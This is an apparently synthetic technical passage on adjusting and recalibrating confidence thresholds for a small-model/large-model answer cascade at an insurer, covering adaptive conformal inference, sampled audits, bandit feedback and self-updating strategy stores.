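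Instead of waiting for an alarm, the insurer could move the threshold after every question. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, introduced such a rule for prediction sets. Applied to a threshold λ, it is

λ_next = λ + γ(err − α),

where err is 1 if the small model accepted a wrong answer and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. With α at 5% and γ at 0.005, the value they used in their experiments, an accepted error raises the threshold by 0.00475 and any other outcome lowers it by 0.00025. One error cancels 19 questions without one.

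The long-run guarantee needs no assumption about the data. After T questions, the threshold has changed by γ times the number of accepted errors minus αT. It can't rise above 1 + γ, because once it passes 1, the highest possible score, the pipeline accepts nothing and so can't add accepted errors. If the threshold starts at 0.80, accepted errors can therefore exceed αT by at most (1 + γ − 0.80)/γ, or 41. Over 10,000 questions, accepted errors can't exceed 5.41% of the questions, however the users, prompts or models change.

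This share is an error contribution, because escalated questions count as error-free. To control the accepted-error rate, the insurer would move the threshold only after accepted answers. The same argument then limits the excess to 41 errors, but if the threshold rises above every score, the pipeline accepts no more answers and the threshold stays where it is.

The guarantee also allows bad stretches. A pipeline that makes no errors on its first 5,000 questions and errs on 10% of the next 5,000 still meets a 5% average. The rule can cause this, because it lowers the threshold during a quiet season and leaves it too lax when harder questions arrive. A larger γ shortens the bad stretch but makes the threshold swing more in normal times. Gibbs and Candès tested the rule on stock market volatility. Its error rate over two-year windows varied no more than chance would explain, while a fixed rule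 failed badly for the mortgage company Fannie Mae in 2008. Unlike the insurer, Gibbs and Candès learned every outcome by the next day.

### Adjusting with audited answers only

If staff audit each accepted answer with probability q, the insurer can divide the threshold step after an audited answer by q and leave the threshold unchanged after an unaudited one. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) developed a rule for outcomes that are only sometimes observed, and *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (2026) gives a version weighted in this way. The average step is the same as if every answer were audited, so the long-run guarantee still holds on average over the random choice of audits. Escalated questions need no audit, because they can't be accepted errors.

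Auditing only a sample of answers makes the limit fall more slowly. If the insurer audits one accepted answer in 60 and leaves γ at 0.005, a single audited error would raise the threshold by 0.285, for example from 0.80 to above 1. To keep the jump at 0.00475, the insurer has to make γ 60 times smaller. The limit then takes 600,000 questions instead of 10,000 to fall to 5.41%, which is more than a year at 10,000 questions a week.

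*Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) adjusts the threshold using a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on each answer the user sees. Its method, ExAUL, keeps a weight for each of 1,000 thresholds and draws one at random for each question, with heavier thresholds more likely to be drawn. If ExAUL shows an answer that scored 0.70, every other threshold up to 0.70 would have shown it too, so the user's reaction applies to them as well. If ExAUL abstains, all thresholds above the answer's score would also have abstained. It uses this information to reduce the weight of thresholds that did badly.

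ExAUL limits the accepted-error rate over the whole stream, even if an adversary chooses the questions. But the limit is loose. With 30,000 questions and a 10% failure probability, the theorem allows the rate to exceed the target by about 7 percentage points, even if the system answers everything.

The experiments also show that a limit on the error rate across the whole stream doesn't limit the rate for each kind of question. Lee and colleagues mixed easier questions from TriviaQA with harder ones from Natural Questions and set a 10% target. With 80% hard questions mixed in at random, the accepted-error rate after 60,000 questions was 13.8% for GPT-5.4 and 13.0% for Llama-3.1-8B. Across the mixes, the rate was about 16% to 21% on the hard questions and 5% to 7% on the easy ones.

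A model supplied the feedback in these tests, and it reacted to every answer shown. Real users choose when to react and may approve of a wrong answer that reads well. The insurer should therefore rely on its random audit for evidence. With only 100 marks a week, a fixed threshold and a sequential test are the better choice.

### Cascades that learn while running

Some cascades change the weak model's behaviour on purpose. *From Deferral to Learning* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes Inter-Cascade, in which the strong model answers an escalated question and also writes a general strategy for similar ones. For each new question, the system adds the two most relevant stored strategies to the weak model's prompt. On the mathematics benchmark MetaMath, this cut the share of questions sent to the strong model from 49.3% to 23.7%.

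Wu and colleagues use the calibration method of Jung and colleagues to set the threshold while the store is empty, then leave it unchanged. They say the savings come "while strictly adhering to risk tolerance guarantees". But every new strategy changes the prompt, and the original certificate doesn't cover changed prompts.

Their theorem doesn't close this gap. It assumes that, at the same threshold, the weak model accepts at least as many answers as before and gets no more of them wrong. That assumption almost directly implies that the upper bound on the error rate falls. The operator still needs to know whether the strategies prevent additional errors.

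The paper's results imply the following figures for answers that the weak model accepted.

| Benchmark | Target error | Error rate, no store | Error rate, with strategies | Accepted errors per 100 questions, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Symbolic | 60% | 73.8% | 39.8% | 30.0, 27.5 |
| GSM-Plus | 60% | 66.7% | 49.9% | 35.8, 33.7 |
| MetaMath | 40% | 43.8% | 29.2% | 22.2, 22.3 |
| NASA-History | 20% | 24.5% | 24.6% | 18.0, 19.1 |

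The strategies clearly helped on the three mathematics benchmarks. On NASA-History, accepted errors increased, so the theorem's assumption failed, and the error rate stayed above the target. When Wu and colleagues stored past questions and answers without strategies, the error rate on NASA-History rose to 34.4% at the same threshold, although the weak model accepted fewer than half as many answers.

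The cascade without a store missed its target on all four benchmarks, so the learning version had no working guarantee to preserve. The likely reason is that Wu and colleagues set the failure probability for the weak model at 60% or 70%. At such values, a threshold can pass even when its observed error rate is slightly above the target.

An insurer that wants this kind of learning can update the store in batches. It freezes each new version, certifies a threshold for it and then deploys both together. The calibration questions must not be among those that produced the strategies, or the small model's prompt will contain their answers.

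### When and how to recalibrate

The insurer should write down its recalibration procedure before launch, so that nobody has to invent one during an incident.

1. Planned changes come first. Before the insurer releases a new prompt, model, document collection, strategy store or marking standard, it certifies a new threshold for the changed pipeline.
2. A change in the escalation rate or the scores leads to a larger audit. An alarm from the sequential test leads to recalibration.
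3. After an alarm, the insurer stops accepting the small model's answers. If the audited errors all concern one topic, it can escalate just that topic while it checks the others. Moving to a stricter threshold from the old certified list isn't enough, because that certificate also applies to the old population.
4. The small model keeps drafting answers in the background, and staff mark a fresh random sample of them. A weekly audit of 100 is too slow for this, so the plan has to include staff time for several hundred marks.
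5. The insurer tests thresholds on the fresh sample, puts the new one into use and restarts the sequential test at 1.

The insurer can stop accepting the small model's answers at little cost if the large model can take over. Sending the large model the other 6,000 questions costs $120 a week at 2 cents a call, whereas sending them to clerks at $4 each would cost $24,000. The insurer must also audit the large model's answers during this time, because that model's threshold was set for a different mix of questions.

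Staff can reuse the marks that set off the alarm to find out what went wrong and to choose where to start searching for a new threshold. They shouldn't use those marks to certify the new threshold, because the audit stopped when errors were unusually frequent. Audit marks also come only from answers above the old threshold, so they provide no evidence for a lower one. If the prompt or model changed but the traffic didn't, staff can reuse the old calibration questions as long as they mark the new answers.

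Recalibrations also have to share one failure probability, as repeated attempts at a certificate do. To keep the total at 10% with four recalibrations a year, the insurer has to run each one at 2.5%. For a 5% target, this raises the minimum number of accepted answers, with no errors among them, from 45 to 72.
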